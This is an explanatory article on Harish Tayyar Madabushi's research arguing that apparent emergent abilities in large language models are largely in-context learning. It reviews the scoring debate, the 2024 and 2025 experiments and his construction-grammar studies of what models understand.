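# Harish Tayyar Madabushi on emergent abilities, in-context learning and existential risk from language models

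## The researcher and the debate over emergent abilities

Harish Tayyar Madabushi works at the University of Bath in England on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He and four colleagues wrote *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had seemed to gain new skills suddenly as they grew. It traces those skills to the models' ability to pick up a task from examples, combined with memory and a command of language. Tayyar Madabushi and his university publicly concluded that such models pose no existential threat to humanity.

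Tayyar Madabushi came to the subject from linguistics as much as from engineering. According to his Bath profile, he founded and ran a social media analytics company in Singapore before taking a doctorate in automated question answering at the University of Birmingham. A speaker page on Underline, a site for conference talks, lists him as a Lecturer at Birmingham and includes his 2020 talk on testing BERT, an early language model, against Construction Grammar, a theory in which speakers learn pairings of form and meaning. A later Underline page, with talks from 2021 and 2022, lists him as a Research Associate at Sheffield, working largely on idioms. By May 2024 he was a Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence at Bath, according to the organisers of the MWE-UD workshop, where he was a keynote speaker. His Bath profile now lists him as an Associate Professor (Senior Lecturer). His stated interest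 has hardly changed across these posts. He wants to combine what linguists know about how people learn language with the study of what neural networks learn from text.

### Models, prompts and examples

Pre-training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numerical weights on its internal connections, until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text, and may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning then trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses so that it follows requests.

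A user can put the same task to either kind of model in two ways. A zero-shot prompt holds the task and no worked examples:

> What is 23 × 17?

A few-shot prompt puts some solved cases first:

> 12 × 11 = 132
> 31 × 14 = 434
> 23 × 17 =

The model's weights are the same in both cases, so if it does better on the second prompt, it has drawn on the examples in that prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL). Lu and colleagues note on their project page that both base models and instruction-tuned models can do it. A better score doesn't show whether the examples taught the model how to multiply or only made clear that multiplication was wanted.

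### What counted as emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the term "emergent ability" its usual meaning, which is an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", and Wei and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition, like water freezing.

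"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted published results for each model, with the computation used in training on one axis and the score on a task on the other. It counted a task as emergent if scores stayed close to what random guessing would get and then rose well above that. Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers is the standard example. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. On a benchmark of 57 subjects from history to law, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Most of these results were few-shot, which matters a good deal for Tayyar Madabushi's later argument.

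Wei and colleagues also counted as emergent techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model for intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, instruction tuning worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

One of their cases shows that informed people could badly misjudge what larger models would be able to do. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance.

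However, the threshold for an ability can vary between models. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because it had better training data. The definition's contrast between smaller and larger models therefore does not always hold across model families.

The safety worry follows from the definition. If abilities appear unpredictably, dangerous ones might too, and testing today's model would reveal little about the next. Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among risks that might appear only in future models. They add that nobody knows the full range of tasks that existing models can already do. The concern soon reached a wider public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), more than 1,000 technology leaders signed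 an open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and referred to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities."

### The scoring objection

In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They started from the well-established finding that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, which means the probability of getting any single token right rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly *p* to the power of *L*.

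For a five-token answer the arithmetic runs as follows:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column falls steadily as the model improves, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set makes early progress even harder to see. With 100 questions, the model in the top row will usually get none right and appear to have no ability, although it has made some progress. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false but find that the resulting curves still resemble the published ones.

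Multiple-choice tests create a similar effect with a single token. If a model raises the probability it assigns to the correct one of two options from 0.45 to 0.55, its grade on that question jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared distance between that probability and 1, falls only from about 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' outputs but changed the scoring to token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be changed to correct the answer. The sharp rise became gradual. Under the original all-or-nothing scoring, but with many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of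 the emergent abilities claimed on it. Finally, they deliberately produced "emergent" jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

That is good evidence that the scoring method can make an ability appear to jump. It is weaker evidence that scoring explains every jump, and the paper explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The experiments do not establish this, because making a known curve look smooth is easier than predicting its next point.

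Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, made much the same complaint in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He grants that a smooth substitute measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In 2022 his own team found that prediction error on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when those scores would rise. Wei also points to tasks, including transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the jump still appears under a less strict measure.

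Wei seems right about usefulness, and reasoning tasks strengthen his case. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post from December 2023, compares the situation to an athlete whose jump height improves steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning is like a row of such hurdles. One bad step can ruin the rest, so all-or-nothing scoring describes the task accurately. Before anyone has solved a complex task, researchers also may not know which steps to measure separately. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford work does not explain how to predict which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

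### Whether, when and how

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate whether a jump in performance is real, whether anyone could have predicted it, and what mechanism produces the ability. A jump in exact answers may be real for everyone who needs exact answers, yet predictable by someone who tracks the right substitute measure. A dangerous skill could grow smoothly and visibly and still be just as dangerous. Researchers also cannot tell from the shape of a performance curve how the network arrives at its answers.

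Schaeffer and colleagues address whether the jumps are real and predictable, while Tayyar Madabushi's paper with Lu and colleagues is mainly about mechanism. Lu and colleagues accept that large models do well on the tasks in question, and ask whether the models reason or rely on in-context learning. They argue that a test with examples in the prompt shows what a model can do after being shown how, not what it can do unaided. They also say that the abilities are neither inherently unpredictable nor uncontrollable, but they base this on the mechanism rather than on the performance curves. Their claim therefore does not depend on whether the scoring objection is correct.

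Wei and colleagues use "emergent" to describe how a score changes with model size, but in the 2024 paper an ability that in-context learning can explain is not truly emergent, however sharply its score rises. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) list several competing definitions in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since revised to include work from 2026. They also review the newer evidence, which is mixed.

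Berti and colleagues think the Stanford case against the jumps being real is less robust than it seems. They consider token edit distance an odd measure of arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. They also object that a logarithmic axis in the Stanford plots makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which abrupt changes persist under continuous measures. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models memorised almost nothing until they passed a critical size, when they began to learn the facts. This transition was visible in the prediction error itself.

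Sun and Wang (2025) found the opposite pattern when they analysed thousands of publicly released models. None of their twelve benchmarks showed a sharp threshold. A study by Zhao and colleagues (2026) may reconcile the two findings. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition tasks, varying the random starting point. Near the critical size, runs either failed or succeeded, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A curve drawn from one run at each size could therefore jump, while the average over many runs climbed gradually. Developers rarely train a very large model more than once or twice, so chance may partly explain the shape of a published curve.

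Researchers have become better at predicting when abilities will appear, though their methods have limits. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that several abilities appeared once pre-training error fell below a certain value, largely regardless of model size. That looks like the substitute measure Wei was asking for. But Elhady and colleagues (2025) adapted an English-centred model to Basque and other languages, with and without some English text in the mix. The two versions predicted the new language almost equally well but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. The version without English lost most of its in-context learning early on, well before its test scores fell behind. This result fits Tayyar Madabushi's argument, since it suggests that much of what such tests measure depends on in-context learning.

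*Agentic Large Language Models*, a text of October 2026, still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. Berti and colleagues prefer to judge emergence by mechanism. They follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who hold that the shape of an accuracy curve cannot settle whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers must find the internal process responsible. Berti and colleagues' best example is a study by Yang and colleagues (2025), who found a circuit that turns tokens into abstract variables, works out the pattern among the variables, and converts the result back into tokens. The circuit was present in models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families, but four versions of the much older GPT-2 lacked a robust form of it. Berti and colleagues read this as evidence of genuine symbolic computation. In at least one of the tasks, though, the model had to pick up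 the rule from the prompt, so the circuit could equally be part of how in-context learning works.

They consider the 2024 paper valuable for its time but question its relevance now that newer models exist. They cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on school mathematics problems. Such scores are evidence against any claim that models of this kind cannot do these tasks. The scores are weaker evidence against a claim about how the models do them, because a high score can come from reasoning, in-context learning or memory, and Lu and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish between these.

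## What the 2024 paper tested and found

When a model does well on a task after training on it, researchers don't call the ability emergent. Lu and colleagues apply the same rule to examples in a prompt. They cite theoretical work suggesting that in-context learning resembles a small round of training, in which the model fits a function to the examples as it processes them. Their argument depends only on the examples helping, whether or not this is the exact mechanism, so they look for emergence with in-context learning removed.

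They also had a practical reason to suspect in-context learning, which grows stronger with model size and becomes useful at about the same scale at which abilities had seemed to emerge. Wei and colleagues relied mostly on few-shot tests, so a sudden rise in a score might reflect only better use of the examples.

On the paper's project page, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues offer an analogy. A model trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a dataset of sentence pairs, can learn to tell whether one sentence follows from the other, but nobody would conclude that it had learned to reason in general or expect it to solve logic puzzles. The analogy fits a model trained on a whole dataset better than one that has seen five examples. Five examples carry very little information, so most of what the model uses to answer must come from pre-training.

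Lu and colleagues also separate formal from functional linguistic ability, following Mahowald and colleagues (2023). Formal ability is command of the rules and patterns of language. Functional ability covers what people need to use language in the world, such as common sense and social awareness. Nobody doubts that language models have a great deal of formal ability. The dispute is about functional abilities, especially reasoning, because those might be dangerous if they appeared without warning.

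### Models, tasks and scoring

The experiments covered 20 models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families, ranging from 60 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). Most were tested in pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Lu and colleagues ran each model zero-shot and then with five examples in the prompt.

The researchers chose 22 tasks. Fourteen came from the 17 BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had called emergent in GPT-3; they dropped the other three because free-form answers were hard to score automatically. For comparison, they drew seven more at random from the rest of BIG-Bench and added GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Only the GPT and T5 models were tested on all 22 tasks. The Falcon and LLaMA models were tested on four, so the evidence from those families is much more limited than the total of 22 suggests.

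When given an ordinary multiple-choice question, base models tended to add more answer options or even new questions, so Lu and colleagues rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence that listed the options and ended with words like "but the correct answer is". For most tasks, they used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to find the option closest to the model's output, and marked the output correct if that option was the right one. For arithmetic and word-code tasks, they required an exact match. To address Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about scoring, they also measured edit distance, and found the same lack of emergence.

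To check their set-up, Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors gave examples to the instruction-tuned models and reproduced the earlier findings of emergence. This shows that the scoring could detect success, but it doesn't show that a base model without examples had understood the task.

### What GPT-3 did without examples

The central result concerns the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3. Without examples, it beat guessing on 13 of the 22 tasks:

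| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Clearly above guessing, not predictable from smaller models | Nonsense-word grammar, Hindu knowledge |
| Above guessing by under 5 points, not predictable | Misconceptions, Strategy QA |
| Above guessing, predictable | Implicatures, Commonsense QA, analytic entailment, common morpheme, fact checking, phrase relatedness, physical intuition, Social IQA, strange stories |
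| No better than guessing | Causal judgement, English proverbs, rhyming, tracking shuffled objects, GSM8K, Codenames, figures of speech, logical deduction, modified arithmetic |

In the nonsense-word grammar task, a model must, for example, identify which invented word in a sentence is the verb. This formal task came from the comparison set, so earlier work had not called it emergent. The Hindu knowledge task consists of questions about mythology and requires only recall. Lu and colleagues conclude that no functional ability emerged in GPT-3 once they removed in-context learning.

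This finding is consistent with GPT-3 having some functional abilities. GPT-3 scored above chance on Social IQA, which asks what people in a short story would do or feel, even though the researchers judged that memory could solve none of the 50 questions they inspected. The same was true of the strange stories and implicatures tasks, and nearly true of Commonsense QA, where they judged that memory could solve 3 of 50. These abilities did not count as emergent because they were predictable from smaller models' scores.

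Later descriptions omit this distinction. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which sets out Tayyar Madabushi's later account of language models, describes the result as showing that base models cannot solve benchmark tasks without examples. Berti and colleagues write that the models were only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. Neither summary fits the results on the 13 tasks above.

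The conclusion also depends on several judgement calls. Three tasks that Lu and colleagues classify as functional (Hindu knowledge, Misconceptions and Strategy QA) met their formal test for emergence. They discount Hindu knowledge because a model can answer it from memory, and the other two because the gains were small. Setting recall aside is reasonable. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025) on models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As the models grew, their answers to trivia questions tracked word patterns in the training text more closely, while the link weakened for school mathematics. But Strategy QA doesn't test only recall. Lu and colleagues judged that a model could answer only 27 of 50 questions from memory, and that the rest required combining facts.

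The standard for predictability is even looser. The paper compares four base GPT models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and gives no numerical rule for when a large model's score counts as predictable. The results also changed with the prompt. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-3 beat guessing on only seven tasks, and its performance on physical intuition now looked unpredictable. Lu and colleagues attributed that to memory. They also discounted a gain on common morpheme, which they describe at this point in the paper as needing reasoning, because the test has only 50 questions.

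### Missing ability or missed instruction

A critic could accept all of these scores and still reject the conclusion, because the prompts may have failed to elicit an ability the base model already had. On this view, examples and instruction tuning bring out abilities acquired in pre-training, and a zero-shot test of a base model measures how well it interprets the request as much as how well it can do the task.

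Lu and colleagues anticipated this, so they rewrote the prompts and tried several variants. One of the researchers also read 50 outputs for each task except the three that needed exact matches. They report that the base models seemed to understand what the tasks required, for instance by giving yes-or-no answers to questions about causal judgement.

Their own hand-marking is less reassuring on other tasks. In Implicatures, the model has to decide whether a speaker's indirect reply means yes or no. The automatic method marked 58% of the sampled outputs correct, while the human reader accepted 6%. Random yes-or-no answers would have scored about 48%, so most of these outputs probably contained no usable answer. On Analytic entailment, the score fell from 48% with automatic marking to 14% by hand. The authors correctly point out that such errors raise the models' scores and so can't have hidden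 an emergent ability. However, a score far below guessing suggests that the model wasn't answering the question, in which case the test provides little evidence about whether it could have.

Hand-marking raised the Commonsense QA score from 36% to 54%, compared with 20% for guessing. This is the paper's best evidence that a base model can do a functional task without examples. On Social IQA the hand-marked score was 38% against 34%, a difference too small to rule out luck with only 50 questions.

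Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option would have been a better test, since the model wouldn't need to produce a neatly formatted answer. Lu and colleagues considered something similar but found it impractical for models they could access only through a company's interface.

On the project page, Lu and colleagues also argue that if models really reasoned, they wouldn't invent facts, need carefully worded prompts, or reach correct answers through contradictory steps. They expect the same conclusions to hold for GPT-4 because it has these faults too, although they couldn't test its base version. These faults are good evidence that reasoning in such models is unreliable, but they don't show that it is absent, since people who can reason also misread badly worded questions and sometimes reach the right answer through faulty steps.

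Their better evidence is that large models can follow examples with deliberately reversed labels, so that "positive" means negative. Such a prompt must do more than remind the model of a familiar task. But research is divided on how far this goes. Tayyar Madabushi's follow-up paper cites work by Wies and colleagues (2023) suggesting that in-context learning may be more about identifying a task than learning it, and other studies suggesting that models can also learn tasks absent from their pre-training. If in-context learning is mostly task identification, a few-shot score is fairly strong evidence of what the model could already do.

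### Implicit in-context learning

Instruction-tuned models pose a problem for the argument because they answer requests that contain no examples. Lu and colleagues propose that they do so by "implicit in-context learning". Instruction-tuning data pairs many phrasings of a request with task inputs and answers. A model trained on it might learn to convert a request into the internal form that a set of examples would have produced, and then answer it using the same mechanism as in-context learning. If asked "What is 23 × 17?", it would behave as though it had just seen several solved multiplications. The researchers don't claim that the model writes out hidden examples, and they leave the details of the mechanism to future work.

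Lu and colleagues tested the idea by comparing GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters that benefits from examples, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters that is too small to benefit from them. They gave examples only to GPT-J. They reasoned that if instruction tuning produced something fundamentally unlike in-context learning, the two models should not succeed on substantially the same tasks.

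The researchers left out modified arithmetic, which makes no sense without examples. On 16 of the remaining 21 tasks, GPT-J and Flan-T5-large either both beat guessing or both failed to. Only GPT-J beat guessing on Hindu knowledge, analytic entailment and implicatures, and only Flan-T5-large did on Codenames and logical deduction.

Sixteen out of 21 sounds like a lot, but two unrelated models would agree fairly often. If one model passes *a* of *n* tasks and the other passes *b*, and their successes are independent, the expected number of agreements is

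(*ab* + (*n* − *a*)(*n* − *b*)) / *n*.

If GPT-J passed 13 tasks and Flan-T5-large passed 12, which is consistent with the five mismatches, their results would match on about 11 tasks by chance. They would match on 16 or more about 3% of the time, so the overlap probably isn't pure coincidence. The number of matches expected by chance stays between roughly 10 and 13 for any similar pair of totals from 6 to 16.

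The weakest step in this part of the paper is the prediction that a reasoning model and a model using in-context learning should succeed on different tasks. Two models can succeed on the same tasks without sharing a mechanism, because any two competent systems will tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild would also overlap on a mixed arithmetic test. To make the test informative, the researchers would have needed to show that the two models agree more than task difficulty alone explains, perhaps by comparing their errors question by question.

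A second test compared Flan-T5-large with two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, each more than 200 times its size, all without examples. The newer version, text-davinci-003, was trained extensively on program code, and Lu and colleagues describe it as the model behind ChatGPT without the ability to chat. They counted a task as solved if a model did better than guessing. By that standard, the models agreed on 16 of 22 tasks. Some of the disagreements were on recall tasks, where the larger models did better. Lu and colleagues infer that neither size nor code training makes much difference to which tasks a tuned model can solve. But a model that scored 35% on a four-option test and one that scored 95% would both count as solving it.

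Two studies that looked inside models support different conclusions. In *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that examples shift the internal states of LLaMA-2 models much as tuning on those examples would, though this depended on which examples they used. That result supports a close relationship between in-context learning and instruction tuning. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) examined attention heads, the components that move information between words in a model. The researchers identified the heads most useful for inferring a task from instructions and those most useful for inferring it from examples, then recorded each set's average activity as a compact signal for the task. When they chose heads using one kind of prompt and recorded their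 activity on the other, the signals always worked less well than the matched ones, and signals from unrelated heads worked even less well. Instructions and examples therefore seem to share some mechanisms, but fewer than the simplest form of implicit in-context learning would require.

### The 2025 follow-up

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, improved on the design by comparing each base model with tuned versions of itself. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral at 7 billion. If tuning adds fundamentally new abilities, a tuned model should solve tasks that its base model can't solve even with examples.

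These are some of the scores for the larger LLaMA-2, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Causal judgement | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Question–answer inference (QNLI) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
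| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

On the first four tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, the base model with examples did slightly better than the tuned model. The tuned model's large lead on SNLI is unsurprising, because it had trained on SNLI. QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, was not in the tuning data, yet the tuned model beat guessing by almost 12 points, while the base model gained nothing from examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute such gains to related inference tasks in the tuning mix. Even so, their statement that tuned models couldn't solve anything the base model couldn't holds for the unfamiliar tasks but not for every task tested.

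The GSM8K row also supports the critic's argument. A base model scored 0.7% on a test where guessing gets 25%, so it clearly wasn't choosing an answer. It reached 58% with some solved problems in the prompt, and a few solved problems cannot have taught it school mathematics.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the two kinds of model across tasks. Ranking the published averages for this model gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 between the base model with examples and the tuned model, where 1 would mean that the tasks rank in the same order for both. Part of that might come from the tests themselves, since guessing scores 14% on one and 50% on another. The base model without examples, which was close to guessing on almost every task, still correlates with the tuned model at about 0.46. However, the correlation with examples is about 0.70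 on the 14 tasks scored by BERTScore after subtracting the guessing score from each, so the relationship looks real.

The checks for other explanations gave less clear results. Translating the Social IQA prompt into Scottish Gaelic lowered every model's score to the level of guessing. Making the English prompt more convoluted eventually lowered the scores of both base and tuned models, but the first rewording lowered the base model's score by 11 points and left the tuned model's unchanged. This suggests that tuning does make a model better at understanding requests. In a supplementary set of inference tasks, correlations between settings ranged from 0.36, which was not significant, to 0.78. Mistral's tuned version often added extra text and emojis to its answers, which made its scores hard to interpret. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some test questions had appeared in the models'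 pre-training data.

One would expect a strong correlation if tuned models rely on implicit in-context learning, but also if pre-training supplies the abilities and tuning merely makes them easier to use. The study is therefore decent evidence against modest instruction tuning creating reasoning from nothing, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters tuned on 20,000 examples. The results don't show which of the other two explanations is correct.

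One experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers trained a variant called SampleGen to write its own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned base model. The base model scored 54% on Social IQA and 52% on GSM8K, far above its results without examples. A model can evidently be trained to turn a request into useful examples. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model has had no such training, and the researchers acknowledge that even SampleGen's final answers may not depend on the examples it writes.

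## What he thinks language models understand

The experiments on in-context learning don't settle what a model understands when it answers correctly. Tayyar Madabushi also studies that question as a linguist, by testing models on sentences whose meaning doesn't come from their words alone.

*CxGBERT* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2020) explains Construction Grammar with the example "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino". Sneezing isn't a way of moving things, and the verb doesn't normally take an object, yet English speakers see at once that the sneeze moved the foam. According to Construction Grammar, that meaning comes from the sentence pattern, called the caused-motion construction, just as it does in "She pushed the plate out of the way". Other constructions have some fixed words, as in "the more I think about it, the less I like it".

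Such patterns help researchers tell whether a model understands meaning or only recalls wording. Its training data may contain "spill the beans" thousands of times, so it could explain the idiom from memory. If it correctly interprets an unusual verb in the caused-motion pattern, it has probably learned something about the pattern. Researchers need new sentences for this test, because the cappuccino example is now so famous that a model may have memorized it.

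The 2020 study tested BERT on over 21,000 constructions that an algorithm had extracted from text. BERT had to judge whether two Wikipedia sentences shared a construction. After training on 500 pairs, it was right about 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Five hundred pairs can't include an example of every construction, so BERT must have picked up much of the relevant information in pre-training. However, *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) objects that no linguist had checked the list. A model can recognise a short pattern without understanding much, and Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors admit that many of the patterns were short, such as a modal verb followed by "be" and a past participle.

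### Testing the meaning

Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors tested meaning more directly in *From Form to Function* (Bonial, Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025). They took about 500 real sentences covering ten constructions. For each sentence, a team member wrote three statements: one that must be true if the sentence is true, one that can't be true, and one that may or may not be. For instance, if "I had brushed my hair smooth" is true, the brushing must have made the speaker's hair smooth. The resulting benchmark, CoGS-NLI, has 1,500 items.

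On a test set of 391 items, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89% without examples and 94% with three examples that used the same constructions. GPT-3.5's score rose from 74% to 83%. Three examples from the general SNLI dataset lowered it to 69%, so the improvement didn't come merely from practice at the task. Bonial and colleagues are cautious about what the high scores mean, because some items contain a shortcut. In one sentence, people "frantically scrambled to the rear of the sub", and the false statement describes them as calm. A model can reject the statement by comparing "frantically" with "calm", without using the construction.

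Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, also with Tayyar Madabushi, set a harder test using constructions that look identical but differ in meaning. In "He hammered the metal flat", the hammering made the metal flat. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same grammatical form, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh. The researchers wrote 435 items on common constructions and 99 on less common look-alikes. These are the percentages correct without examples:

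| | Common constructions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o on the look-alikes. Giving the models three examples didn't help either of them. Scivetti and colleagues conclude that models give the rarer construction the meaning of the more common one.

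The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but an accuracy score doesn't show what kind of mistake the models made. The intended answer was that "My buying caused the apples to become fresh" contradicts the original sentence. A cautious reader might answer that the original sentence leaves this open, and a model that gave that answer would be marked just as wrong as one that answered that the purchase had made the apples fresh. The human score is also less reliable than it looks, because it measures how often one co-author agreed with the intended answers.

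Training on constructions did little to close the gap. In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on thousands of generated examples. Llama 3.1 improved from 57% to 66% on the common constructions, but only from 33%, the score for guessing, to 39% on the look-alikes. Mistral gained 14 points on the common constructions and one on the look-alikes. Mackintosh and colleagues infer a fundamental limit on abstraction. That seems too strong, because the training examples covered the common constructions but not their look-alikes, and so may have reinforced the tendency the test was meant to detect.

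Later evidence is more favourable to the models. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on "let alone" and three similar phrases. After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should give a higher probability to a continuation in which the tiny rock is easier to lift than to one in which it is harder. The researchers compared these probabilities, then repeated the comparison with "or" in place of "let alone" to control for what the model had already learned about rocks. Several medium-sized models passed, and the researchers conclude that even models with under 400 million parameters can learn these phrases. Models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters failed every test of meaning.

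An earlier study tested a small model on sentences such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", and the model failed. The colours don't indicate which crate is heavier, so awkward test sentences may explain some of the earlier failures. The new study doesn't test look-alikes, so it doesn't overturn the result on hammered metal and fresh apples.

Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, describe another mixed result, with invented idioms. Researchers gave GPT-4o a definition of "winking at pringles" (indulging in frivolity) and one example of its use. The model inferred that a meeting where everyone is "winking at a bunch of chips" is probably unproductive. It can't have memorized this answer, because the idiom didn't exist before the experiment. But GPT-4o and o1 struggled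 with a sentence that combined two invented idioms, "drown the cables" (cutting off communication) and "dance with the deer" (having a deep conversation), though human readers consistently understood it.

### Context-directed extrapolation

Tayyar Madabushi explains this mixture of success and failure as context-directed extrapolation. He set out the account with Melissa Torgbi and Claire Bonial in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. Training leaves a model with a vast store of statistical patterns, or priors. The prompt determines which of them are relevant, and the model extends them to the case at hand. A base model needs examples to pick out the right patterns, whereas an instruction-tuned model can do it from a plain request.

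If a task closely resembles the training text, the model is essentially reciting. If the task is less familiar but patterns from that text still extend to it, the output can look like advanced reasoning. If the relevant patterns are missing, or the prompt fails to activate them, the model produces fluent but false text.

The three researchers illustrate this with a short prompt:

> 1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

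After two completed sums that follow the rule *a* + *b* + 1, a capable base model completes "8 + 3 =" with 12. The researchers cite this as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues argued that such models merely string together likely sequences of words. In ordinary text, 11 almost always follows "8 + 3 =", so a model that only repeated the usual continuation would answer 11.

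The example doesn't rule out the parrot view. After two sums that are each one too high, 12 is the likely continuation of the whole prompt, and a defender of that view can say that the model simply produced it. The current version of *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* concedes in an appendix that the two views are "indistinguishable" for base models alone.

The argument now depends on instruction-tuned models that solve logic puzzles without examples, and on tests with new words. In one test, WinoDict, the prompt defines a made-up verb, "to plest", as "to be scared of". The model must then decide whether the councillors or the demonstrators "plested violence" when the councillors refused a permit. Success on such items is good evidence that a model isn't merely repeating stored phrases. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence, because the larger tuned LLaMA-2 in Bigoulaeva and colleagues'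 study did only a little better than guessing on them.

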